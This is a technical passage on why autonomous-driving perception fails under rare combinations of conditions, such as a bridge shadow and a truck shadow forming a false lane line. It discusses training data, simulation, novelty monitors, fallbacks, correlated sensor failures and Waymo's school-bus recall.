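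Automatic labelling makes finer categories more practical. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* uses large pretrained models to describe images, then searches for combinations of descriptions in which a vision network performs poorly. The method allows for errors in the labels, which matter most when a pair of conditions is rare. If double shadows appeared in 1 image in 500,000, and the labelling model wrongly reported one in 1 image in 10,000, it would produce about 50 false examples for every real one.

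A renderer that treats the sun as a point draws shadow edges that are too sharp, which would exaggerate the false strip of sunlight. But the *LanEvil* tests, where losses were larger under real shadows, suggest that simulation can also understate the problem.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) addresses this by running several simulators during the search and relying on their consensus. This should filter out failures caused by a fault in one simulator, but not errors they all share, such as shadows that are too sharp. A direct check is to repeat some of the simulated scenes with a real truck beside a real bridge on a closed road. These should include scenes the detector passed in simulation as well as those it failed, because testing only the failures would miss shadows that cause problems in reality but not in the simulator.

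## Adding combinations to the training data

If a detector fails when a bridge shadow and a truck shadow coincide, the obvious remedy is to train it on more such scenes. A developer can look for these scenes in recorded drives or make them by editing real images, running a simulator, or using an image generator.

Repeating images already in the dataset is cheaper but achieves little. In the invented dataset of 100,000 images, using each of the two double-shadow images 500 times would raise their share of training to about 1 per cent, enough to affect the average loss. But a large network can memorise two images without learning to handle a new one.

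### Searching recorded drives

A large fleet has probably recorded the missing scenes already, but finding them is hard. In the earlier example, a car encountered the double shadow about once every 139 hours, so a million hours of driving would contain about 7,200 encounters.

An efficient search starts with the checks that take the least computation. Software uses each car's position and the time to keep only the stretches of road where a bridge could be casting a shadow. An object detector then picks out those with a truck in the next lane, and a larger image model checks whether both shadows are on the road. Finally, people review the results and mark the true lines.

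The early filters also reduce false alarms. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 frames, searching every frame would produce about 50 false examples for every real one. If the first filter keeps only the 1 frame in 1,000 that has a bridge shadow, double shadows make up 1 in 500 of the remaining frames, and the same model finds about 20 real examples for every false one. The actual gain would be smaller because the model is more likely to err in frames that already contain one shadow.

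Missed scenes are harder to notice. If the image model fails to recognise double shadows that leave a strip of sunlight resembling paint, the search will return only the easier examples and omit the ones most useful for training the detector.

A search for stated conditions also cannot find a combination that nobody thought to name. Searching for errors can find some of these combinations. For example, software can compare the position of a line that the detector reported 50 metres ahead with the position it measures two seconds later, when the car has reached that point, and save the clip if the two differ. This could catch a strip of sunlight mistaken for a line, even if nobody had thought of elevated slip roads. But if the detector makes the same mistake at both distances, the positions match and the software discards the clip, unless it also checks them against a detailed map.

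### Adding shadows to real images

*Augmentation* means altering existing training images to make new ones. To add a shadow, software draws its outline on the road and darkens the pixels inside. The lane paint does not move, so the old labels remain correct. The developer can also produce many examples of rare arrangements. If 1 truck position in 30 leaves a strip as wide as a lane line, 10,000 images with random positions would include about 330 such strips.

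Adding the two shadows to separate images is probably not enough, since the networks that Mason and colleagues trained on single corruptions did worse on pairs. Both shadows need to be in the same image, but darkening it twice makes the overlap far too dark. A better method treats direct sunlight separately from the light of the sky. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of the sun's disc that the bridge and the truck hide from a point on the road. With the earlier light values, the brightness of asphalt at that point is roughly

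$$1{,}000 + 9{,}000\,(1-a)(1-b)$$

This gives 10,000 in full sun and 1,000 in the shade of either object or both. The formula is less accurate at blurred edges. If each object hides half of the sun, the formula leaves a quarter visible, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to a half, depending on how much the hidden halves overlap. A narrow strip of sunlight between two shadows has such edges.

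Pasted shadows can also have the wrong geometry, because every shadow in a daylight scene has to match the same sun position. With the sun 53 degrees above the horizon, as in the earlier example, a truck 4 metres tall casts a shadow 3 metres long. A shadow copied from a photograph taken with the sun at 30 degrees would be almost 7 metres long, and would cover road that should be sunlit. A flat mask also doesn't bend where a real shadow would run up the side of a car. A network trained on such images may learn to ignore pasted shadows by recognising the editing, without learning to ignore real ones.

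Adding weather to images has the same problem. Drawing streaks of rain over a sunny photograph leaves the road dry and the shadows sharp, whereas real rain wets the road and usually comes with cloud.

### Pasting in the patches that misled the detector

*LanEvil* includes an augmentation method that uses the detector's own errors, so nobody has to identify the condition that caused them. Zhang and colleagues start with images on which the detector scores below average. For each image, software maps the areas that most influenced the output and compares them with the true lane lines. An area with a strong influence but little overlap with any line has probably misled the detector. The software cuts out a rectangle around that area and blends it into other training images without changing their labels. Training then penalises the detector if it reports a line in the patch.

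This raised accuracy by an average of 3.76 points in tests on the detectors LaneATT and UFLD. Existing methods, such as blanking out part of an image or blending two images, raised it by an average of 1.24 points, and training on worst-case noise lowered it by 1.45. The illusions had lowered the two detectors' accuracy by an average of 4.88 points, so the new method would recover about three quarters of the loss, unless it also raised accuracy on unaltered scenes. In the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues also use areas that the detector largely ignored, and report a gain of 4.23 points for lane detectors.

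The tests mostly involved one simulated illusion at a time, so they do not show whether the method helps with combinations. The method puts part of one hard scene into another, but each patch keeps its original lighting, so a rectangle of shade may end up on a sunlit road with nothing to cast it. The patches will not include a false strip that forms only between two shadows unless a hard example already contains one.

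### Simulated scenes

A simulator can calculate a double shadow from the positions of the sun, the bridge and the truck, and it supplies the exact position of each line. The main concern is whether a detector trained on rendered images will work on real ones.

To measure this, Zhang and colleagues trained LaneATT on their simulated roads and tested it on three real datasets. They then trained it further on 100 real images from each dataset. The table compares the F1 scores with those of detectors trained on the full real datasets.

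| Test images | Trained on real images | Trained on simulated images | Simulated, then 100 real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.77 | 91.56 | 94.23 |
| CULane | 76.68 | 69.32 | 73.98 |
| LLAMAS | 93.74 | 89.15 | 92.58 |

Just 100 real images closed between half and three quarters of the gap, which suggests that much of the difference was in appearance.

The researchers also took detectors trained on real images and trained them further on simulated ones. The detectors' scores in the simulator rose by 9 to 15 points, but their scores on real images fell by 0.5 to 1.4. Mixing real and simulated images throughout training might avoid some of this loss.

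The simulated training images contained none of the designed shadows, so neither experiment shows that simulated rare scenes improve detection on real roads. A direct test would be to train two detectors, one with simulated double shadows and one without, and compare them on real double shadows.

### Image generators and their missing combinations

Generative models learn to produce images from examples instead of calculating the light as a simulator does. A generative world model can also continue a video in response to the car's steering. The results can look more realistic than a simulator's, but the generator's training data may lack the same combinations as the detector's, particularly if both learned from the same drives.

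Two studies from 2026 tested this on diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained models to draw a single object in some of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours, then tested them on the rest. An image counted as correct only if both shape and colour were right. Each training set had about 15,000 images, so sets with more combinations had fewer images of each.

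| Combinations in training | Images per combination | Accuracy on the other combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (25%) | about 1,900 | 38.4% |
| 16 (50%) | about 940 | 89.6% |
| 24 (75%) | about 630 | 100% |

The first figure averages three training runs with a standard deviation of 38.4 points, so the outcome depended heavily on chance. In another experiment with 11 of the 32 combinations, the models got the shape right 93 per cent of the time and the colour 94 per cent. The number of colours seen with each shape may matter more than the percentage of combinations covered. With eight shapes and 16 colours, a model trained on 25 per cent of the combinations, or four colours per shape, scored 100 per cent on the rest, though in only one run.

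Training on more combinations did not help with every pair of attributes. Models trained on 75 per cent of the combinations of shape and number of objects drew the right shape only 10 per cent of the time in new combinations, mostly because objects touched and merged. Shadows can also merge, but this may be physically correct.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, tested diffusion models on scenes with several objects. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers withheld more of them from training, and larger training sets only partly made up for this. When asked for two kinds of object that had never appeared together in training, the models often drew only one. A similar error with shadows would be easy to overlook, so a developer who requested 10,000 double shadows and received mostly single ones could wrongly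 record the gap as filled.

Generators also have trouble with exact sizes. Sethi and colleagues asked eight pretrained models for red circles of six sizes, and none did better than chance. The drawn diameter grew by less than 8 pixels for every 100 pixels added to the requested diameter. Drawing a false lane line made of sunlight requires much finer control, because a difference of a few centimetres can affect whether it looks like paint.

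These tests used simple shapes, fairly small models and openly available generators, so a large model trained on driving video may do considerably better. Even so, it seems safer to have a simulator position the lines and shadows, use the generator only to make surfaces look realistic, and check that the generator hasn't moved anything.

### Choosing the mix of training scenes

New scenes also change the balance of the training data, and can make a network worse at something else. Mallak and Maalouf tested this with their steering policy that uses BLIP-2 features. They first trained it on a summer day in the countryside, then added the same countryside at night and finally a city by day. All the training scenes had cars and dry roads. The table gives success rates in per cent. A dash means the paper lists no result.

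| Test environment | Countryside day | Countryside day and night | Countryside day and night, city day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside, day, cars | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Countryside, night, animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Countryside, winter snow, cars | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |
| City, day, cars | 60.6 | 70.1 | – |
| City, day, animals | 63.6 | – | 87.5 |
| City, rain, cars | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
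| City, night, animals | 86.0 | – | 86.8 |

Adding countryside nights raised success in the daytime city from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent and lowered it by 1.7 points in the original environment. Why night scenes would help in a city by day is unclear, and the gain may be partly chance, since with 100 independent episodes per environment it is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Success on countryside nights with animals fell, even though the new training scenes were the closest match to that environment, but this change is also within the range of chance.

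Adding the city had a clearer effect. Success in the daytime city with animals rose from 63.6 to 87.5 per cent, a gain of about four times the standard error, although no training scene contained animals. This suggests that training on one difficult condition can help with combinations that include it.

The three training environments also cover three of the four combinations of countryside or city and day or night. The fourth, a city at night, would directly test compositional generalisation, but the table has no result for it with cars. With animals, the policy trained on all three environments succeeded 86.8 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 86.0 per cent for the policy trained only on countryside days.

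Mallak and Maalouf also report that difficult scenes can partly replace volume. Their evidence comes from vision transformers trained from scratch, each in a single environment:

| Training drives | Average success in changed environments |
|---|---|
| 1 in autumn | 51.5% |
| 5 in spring | 45.4% |
| 5 in winter snow | 50.9% |
| 5 in summer | 52.4% |
| 14 in summer | 57.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 11.8 points from more drives comes from comparing five spring drives with 14 summer drives, so it mixes the effects of volume and season. Within summer, going from five drives to 14 gained only 4.8 points. Training on one autumn drive worked better than training on five spring drives, which supports the idea that content can matter more than volume. But the policies have different home environments, so their averages cover different sets of changed environments. The evidence is too limited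 to show that autumn or snow is generally the better choice.

### Waymo and the school buses

A developer who has found a failure and updated the software still has to show that the update works, which can be difficult, as Waymo's experience with school buses shows. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and remain stopped while its stop arm is out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to do so. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 such incidents, five of them after Waymo had written to assure the district about software updates.

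Waymo told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that it had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced a formal recall in December, it said it believed the updates were sufficient and would not suspend service despite the Texas authorities' request. Waymo also worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", and told The Independent that its performance had improved materially.

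The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update. The review is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

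The update did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo finished the update only about three months into the school year, so even a lower rate of violations could have produced more violations after the update than before it, especially if the cars were also driving more. The absence of citations since March is similarly weak evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman expects that many more violations go unrecorded in places without cameras.

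It is also unclear how much of this was a perception problem, or whether the update involved retraining a network. The recall concerned cars that passed a bus after slowing or stopping, so they had apparently reacted to something. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 in which the car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Several human drivers also passed the bus. It was a clear, dry day, so rare weather or darkness cannot explain the error. More training images might have made the query unnecessary, but they would not have corrected the worker's answer.

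The most informative figure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the update. Waymo could estimate it by searching its recordings for every such encounter, including those its cars handled correctly.

For the double shadow, a developer could keep some bridges out of the new training data and test the retrained detector at those bridges. If it made no errors in 300 independent scenes, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 per cent. The developer should also repeat the older tests, particularly those with faded paint in the shade, because a detector trained to ignore bright strips between shadows may start to ignore real lines.

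## Recognising an unfamiliar combination while driving, and falling back

Retraining cannot cover every combination, so a car also needs a way to detect, while driving, that its perception may be wrong, and a safe way to respond. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) treat detection and recovery as separate parts of a *safety monitor* and find that most research covers only detection.

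### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

One kind of monitor uses the network's own uncertainty. If a segmentation network gives each pixel a probability of being lane paint, values near 0 or 1 indicate low uncertainty and values near 0.5 indicate high uncertainty. The monitor averages this uncertainty over the image. This fails when the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as it may for a strip of sunlight that looks just like paint.

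The other kind of monitor measures how far an image is from the training images. Before the car goes into service, software passes every training image through a network and stores the resulting features. On the road, the monitor computes the new image's features and measures their distance to those of, for example, the 50th-nearest training image. If it used the nearest one, a single odd training image could make a strange scene look familiar. A monitor can also fit a probability density to the stored features and give a high novelty score to images whose features fall where the density is low.

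Researchers usually report two measures of how well such scores work. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95 per cent. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, count familiar images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. A lower FPR95 is better, and guessing gives 95 per cent.

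That threshold would be useless in a car because it rejects 1 familiar frame in 20, which means one false alarm a second at 20 frames a second. If the double shadow appears in 1 frame of 500,000, there would be about 25,000 false alarms for every real one, even if the monitor caught every double shadow. A practical threshold has to reject far fewer familiar frames, so it will miss a larger share of unfamiliar images than the published FPR95.

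An image's familiarity does not reliably indicate whether it is safe, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions.

### Two familiar shadows in an unfamiliar pair

Suppose a car has one novelty check for bridge shadows and another for truck shadows. The invented dataset of 100,000 images has thousands of images of each, so when both shadows appear together, each check correctly returns "familiar". Only a check on the pair would show that just two images contain both.

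The same thing can happen with features. In the earlier worked example, a network represents a bridge shadow as (5, 2), a truck shadow as (2, 3) and the double shadow as (4, 4). The score for the bridge shadow, 2*x* + *y*, is 12 for both the bridge shadow alone and the double shadow. The score for the truck shadow, −*x* + 2*y*, is 4 for both the truck shadow alone and the double shadow. The double shadow therefore gets two scores that are each common in training.

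A distance check that uses both numbers together does better, because the nearest familiar type of scene is 2.24 units away. The double shadow stands out if scenes of one type differ by only half a unit, but not if differences in truck length and sun height spread them over 2 units. Even a successful alarm may be unnecessary, because the double shadow is at (4, 4), where an additive representation should place it, and the lane detector may handle it well.

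Averaging can hide the combination from a monitor. A network typically computes features for each cell of a grid laid over the image, and many monitors keep only each feature's average over the grid. Suppose a false strip of sunlight changes one feature by 10 units in 20 of 2,048 cells. The average then changes by about 0.1 units. If the average varies by 0.5 units between ordinary images, the monitor cannot detect the strip.

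Scoring each cell separately causes other problems. If an ordinary cell exceeds the alarm threshold once in 1,000 images, an ordinary image produces two alarms on average. A cell containing the strip may also look normal, because a lane line is also a bright stripe on dark asphalt.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested monitors on generated pictures of objects with familiar parts in impossible positions. Most existing methods had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60, little better than guessing. A new method, which finds the parts and compares their arrangement with training examples, reached 0.94. On real photographs of object classes that share similar parts, it reached only 0.75. It also processed 1.5 images a second, so a car at 30 metres per second would travel 20 metres between checks. Shadows would be harder still, since they have no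 standard parts or correct arrangement to compare.

### Small obstacles in light fog

Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case by its probability under the training data. A new image *x* with correct labels *y* is a corner case if

$$P_{D}(x, y) \approx 0$$

where *D* is the set of training images and labels. The double shadow qualifies. For detection, however, they divide corner cases into unknown objects, which affect part of an image, and changes in overall appearance, such as fog, and use a different method for each. The double shadow suits neither method, because it contains no unknown object and changes only part of the image.

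Their most relevant experiment combines the two types. They added synthetic fog at three densities to Lost and Found, a dataset of real road scenes with small obstacles. Two networks, U3HS and P2F, had to mark the obstacles, and a separate monitor had to detect the fog from features averaged over the image. For the obstacles, FPR95 is the share of non-obstacle pixels that a network wrongly marks when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of obstacle pixels.

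| | No fog | Light fog | Medium fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS, obstacles, FPR95 | 26.1% | 45.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| P2F, obstacles, FPR95 | 16.8% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Fog monitor, FPR95 | – | 92.3% | 84.6% | 47.8% |
| Fog monitor, AUROC | – | 0.605 | 0.703 | 0.882 |

The lightest fog harmed U3HS the most on this measure, and the fog monitor was then barely better than guessing, so a car that relied on it would have had almost no warning. P2F found the obstacles about as well as before, which shows that the fog had not erased them from the images. P2F would not have needed a fog alarm.

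In a separate test on ordinary street scenes, Schmidt and colleagues found that fog was easier to detect when it harmed the networks' labelling more. They suggest that fog too light to detect is therefore less critical. The U3HS result is a counterexample, because the same light fog mattered much more when the task was to find a small obstacle.

The experiment used only two networks, one dataset and fog added by software. This fog may differ from real fog in ways that affect both the networks and the monitor. Calculating FPR95 also resets the threshold at each fog level, so the table does not show how a network with a fixed threshold would behave. Average precision, another measure, fell by only 4.1 points for U3HS in light fog, from 55.8 to 51.7.

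The networks had trained on clear-weather images, so the fog itself was new to them, rather than a new combination of familiar conditions. It also covered the whole image, so it should have been easier to detect than two familiar shadows. A monitor of this design therefore seems unlikely to notice the double shadow.

### Monitors built on foundation models

Features from large pretrained networks give better novelty scores. Keser and colleagues compared several of these networks as monitors for a system trained on Cityscapes. The best monitor, Grounding DINO with a learned density model, missed at most 2 per cent of images in dense synthetic fog at the FPR95 threshold, whereas a score based on a segmentation network's own uncertainty missed 90 per cent. The Grounding DINO monitor missed 36 per cent in light fog and about as many in real rain.

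The choice of pretrained network strongly affects how many unfamiliar images a monitor misses. With the same kind of density model, two versions of DINOv2 missed 54 and 70 per cent of images in dense fog. *The Constant Eye* (2026) suggests a reason. It found that the features of the newer DINOv3 hardly change when the same scene appears in a different visual style. This helps with steering, because a shadow should not change the car's path, but it gives a monitor little change to detect. A developer may need one set of features for driving and another for monitoring.

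Keser and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar images cause more errors. When they kept only the most familiar quarter of a set of Indian road images, the score of one segmentation network trained on Cityscapes rose from 43.6 to 49.4 per cent. Familiarity therefore predicts errors, but discarding three quarters of the images left most of the shortfall. Their monitors were nearly perfect on images with both new objects and new surroundings. They point out that such images differ more from the training data than images with only one of these changes, but a new combination of two familiar shadows may differ less.

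Other monitors use a vision-language model to judge whether a scene makes sense. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, look for familiar objects in abnormal arrangements, such as traffic lights carried on a truck. After training on about 4,000 images, their model found 90.8 per cent of anomalies and classified 93.8 per cent of images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and anomalous images, those figures imply false alarms on about 3 per cent of normal images, or over 100 an hour at one check a second. But the main difficulty for shadows is that a truck beside a bridge makes sense. The scene is abnormal only relative to the detector's training data, which the language model has no information about.

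The monitor must also be fast. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) reduced the time for one check to about half a second, in which a car on a motorway travels 15 metres. One compression method cut the share of anomalies the model found to 10.6 per cent, so developers need to test the compressed monitor as well as the original.

### Checking the lane instead of the scene

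A monitor can also check the network's output for signs of error. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared the two approaches on LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from seven cameras. They counted a frame as a failure if the mapped lanes were on average more than half a metre from their true positions.

| Information used by the monitor | Method | AUROC |
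|---|---|---|
| Features averaged over each image | novelty | 0.636 |
| Features from the road half of each image | novelty | 0.679 |
| Bird's-eye features, kept in four areas | novelty | 0.729 |
| Road and bird's-eye features | trained on past failures | 0.780 |
| Mapped lanes only | trained on past failures | 0.825 |

Keeping some of the spatial layout helped, although the first three rows also differ in the features used. The mapped lanes alone gave the best result, and adding internal features brought no clear improvement. But when this monitor rejected the 40 per cent of frames it rated riskiest, the network still failed in 23.5 per cent of the rest. The test excluded frames in which no mapped lane matched a true one, so it did not measure the worst losses.

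An output check could catch the error in the earlier example, where a strip of sunlight is mistaken for a lane line and makes a 3.6-metre lane appear 2.46 metres wide. A rule that motorway lanes do not narrow by a metre in a few frames would reject the false line without measuring how unfamiliar the scene is.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the car's behaviour. A vision-language model predicts from video what the car should do, and the monitor compares this with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, the method detected 77.3 per cent of wrong actions, compared with 53.6 per cent when a model judged the video in one step, but it also raised more false alarms. For a car drifting out of its lane under two shadows, "keep to the lane" would be easy to predict. However, the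 comparison requires some of the car's movement, so the monitor cannot raise an alarm until the drift has begun.

### What the car can do after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers' deployment plans include the immediate response to each alarm. The right response depends on the cause. If an object belongs to a class the network was not trained to recognise, there is no correct output to recover. But if a shadow hides the line, the car may still be able to locate it some other way.

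The quickest fallback is to keep steering by the last good estimate of the lane. If the estimated direction is wrong by half a degree, a car travelling at 30 metres per second drifts sideways by 26 centimetres a second. A 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3.6-metre lane has 85 centimetres on each side, so it reaches the line after about three seconds. That is more than enough time to pass under a bridge, which takes 0.4 seconds, but not enough to pass a truck, which takes eight.

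A detailed map helps only while the car can determine its position, and a bridge that shades the lane paint can also block satellite signals. A truck can hide the landmarks that the car uses instead. Koopman adds that maps can be imperfect and that some vehicles lack them in some places. Lidar can often pick out the paint because it reflects more laser light than asphalt. Ordinary radar cannot detect the paint, though it can track barriers and the vehicle ahead.

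Slowing down helps even when the driver does not know what is wrong. Koopman was once driving toward a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed because something seemed wrong. The dog was straining against a cable leash that Koopman could not see. But a car with frequent false alarms would brake for no reason, which is dangerous when a truck is close behind.

Stopping is a poor response to a short shadow. Braking at 3 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second takes 10 seconds and 150 metres, so the car would stop well past the bridge, in a motorway lane. It is probably safer to ease off and follow the last good estimate for a second or two, and to look for a safe place to stop only if the line does not return.

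In an assisted car, the driver is the fallback. At 108 km/h, a driver who needs three seconds to look up and take the wheel travels 90 metres in that time, so when the system suddenly loses track of the lane, the handover works only if the driver is already watching the road.

### When one scene impairs several sensors

Developers often justify extra sensors by multiplying failure rates. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) aims to keep accidents caused by failures such as sensing mistakes below one per billion hours, and notes that testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. Redundancy appears to reduce the testing needed. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) states that if two independent sensing channels each fail with probability *p*, both fail with probability *p*².

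This reasoning depends mostly on the sensors failing independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each lose the lane in about 1 scene of 1,000. Half of those losses come from a rare kind of scene, a wet road under a low sun, where glare dazzles the camera and water weakens the lidar's reflection from the paint.

| Scene | Share of scenes | Camera fails | Lidar fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
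| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.000025% |
| Wet road, low sun | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.025% |

Multiplying the two sensors' overall failure rates predicts that both will fail in 1 in a million scenes. The actual rate is 1 in 4,000, or 250 times as high. The sensors fail independently within each kind of scene, so the difference comes entirely from the shared condition.

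Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...*, give a general approximation. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two failures and *p* is small, the chance that both occur is

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

In the example, *ρ* is 0.25, which gives 0.025 per cent, as in the table. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits the benefit of a second system to a factor of about 100, however small *p* is. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of networks that classified small images of letters and objects. Training the two networks on different images reduced the correlation, but changing the design of one hardly did. Both networks in each pair classified the same images, so a camera and a lidar should have a lower correlation. But proving that a correlation is low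 enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

Using different kinds of sensor helps because they tend to fail differently. The 2017 paper observes that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but that a camera may miss an object while a lidar reports one that is not there. Such a disagreement is easy to detect. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle that compares camera-based and lidar-based perception, but the comparison alone cannot establish which is right, and it misses mistakes that both make. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a stationary object that radar and lidar both fail to separate from the background, and concludes that using sensors with different operating principles can reduce common causes of failure but not eliminate them.

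Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, tested six object detectors and four map-building networks that combine cameras and lidar. Of the 16 disturbances they applied, six paired a camera fault with a lidar fault. For the object detectors, losing several cameras, losing camera frames and receiving incomplete lidar echoes each did little harm alone, but incomplete echoes combined with either camera fault did substantial harm. The loss of backup cues within a single camera image follows the same pattern.

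Some of that harm was unavoidable, because at the highest severity the test removed five of the six camera views, which left little usable input for a network that also lacked good lidar data. These faults were also equipment failures rather than road conditions. Among the weather disturbances, snow was the worst for the map builders. It affected both sensors at once and cut their scores from 62–74 to 19–24. When snow hides the lines from a car's camera, it may therefore also degrade the lidar that the car falls back on.

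### Remote assistance

Driverless services also employ remote assistants, who advise the cars. Koopman considers them essential to current robotaxis outside very restricted conditions, and lists four requirements for using them safely. The car must request help when it needs it. The assistant must understand the situation, including what led up to it. The assistant must also have enough time and control to resolve it. Finally, the company must train, qualify and monitor assistants so that their dangerous mistakes are acceptably rare, because the car usually cannot correct them.

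The first requirement depends on the monitors described above, because a car that assigns high confidence to a false line does not request help. The third rules out help with a double shadow at speed. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene, and a car on a motorway travels hundreds of metres in that time. Remote assistance is therefore mainly useful after the car has slowed or stopped safely, for example when it cannot determine which lines apply at roadworks.

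According to Koopman, industry chief executives describe the help from these staff as optional advice, like phoning a friend. Koopman disagrees, arguing that when staff have to tell a car whether a traffic light is red, the car's safety depends on their answer. The school bus incident of January 2026, in which a Waymo car drove on after a remote worker's wrong answer, supports Koopman's argument.

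Companies also need enough assistants for when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. About eight requests are then in progress at any time, and 15 assistants can normally handle them. If a power cut disables the traffic lights and 300 cars need help within a few minutes, the 15 assistants need 20 minutes to answer every request. Low sun on wet roads could cause a similar surge.
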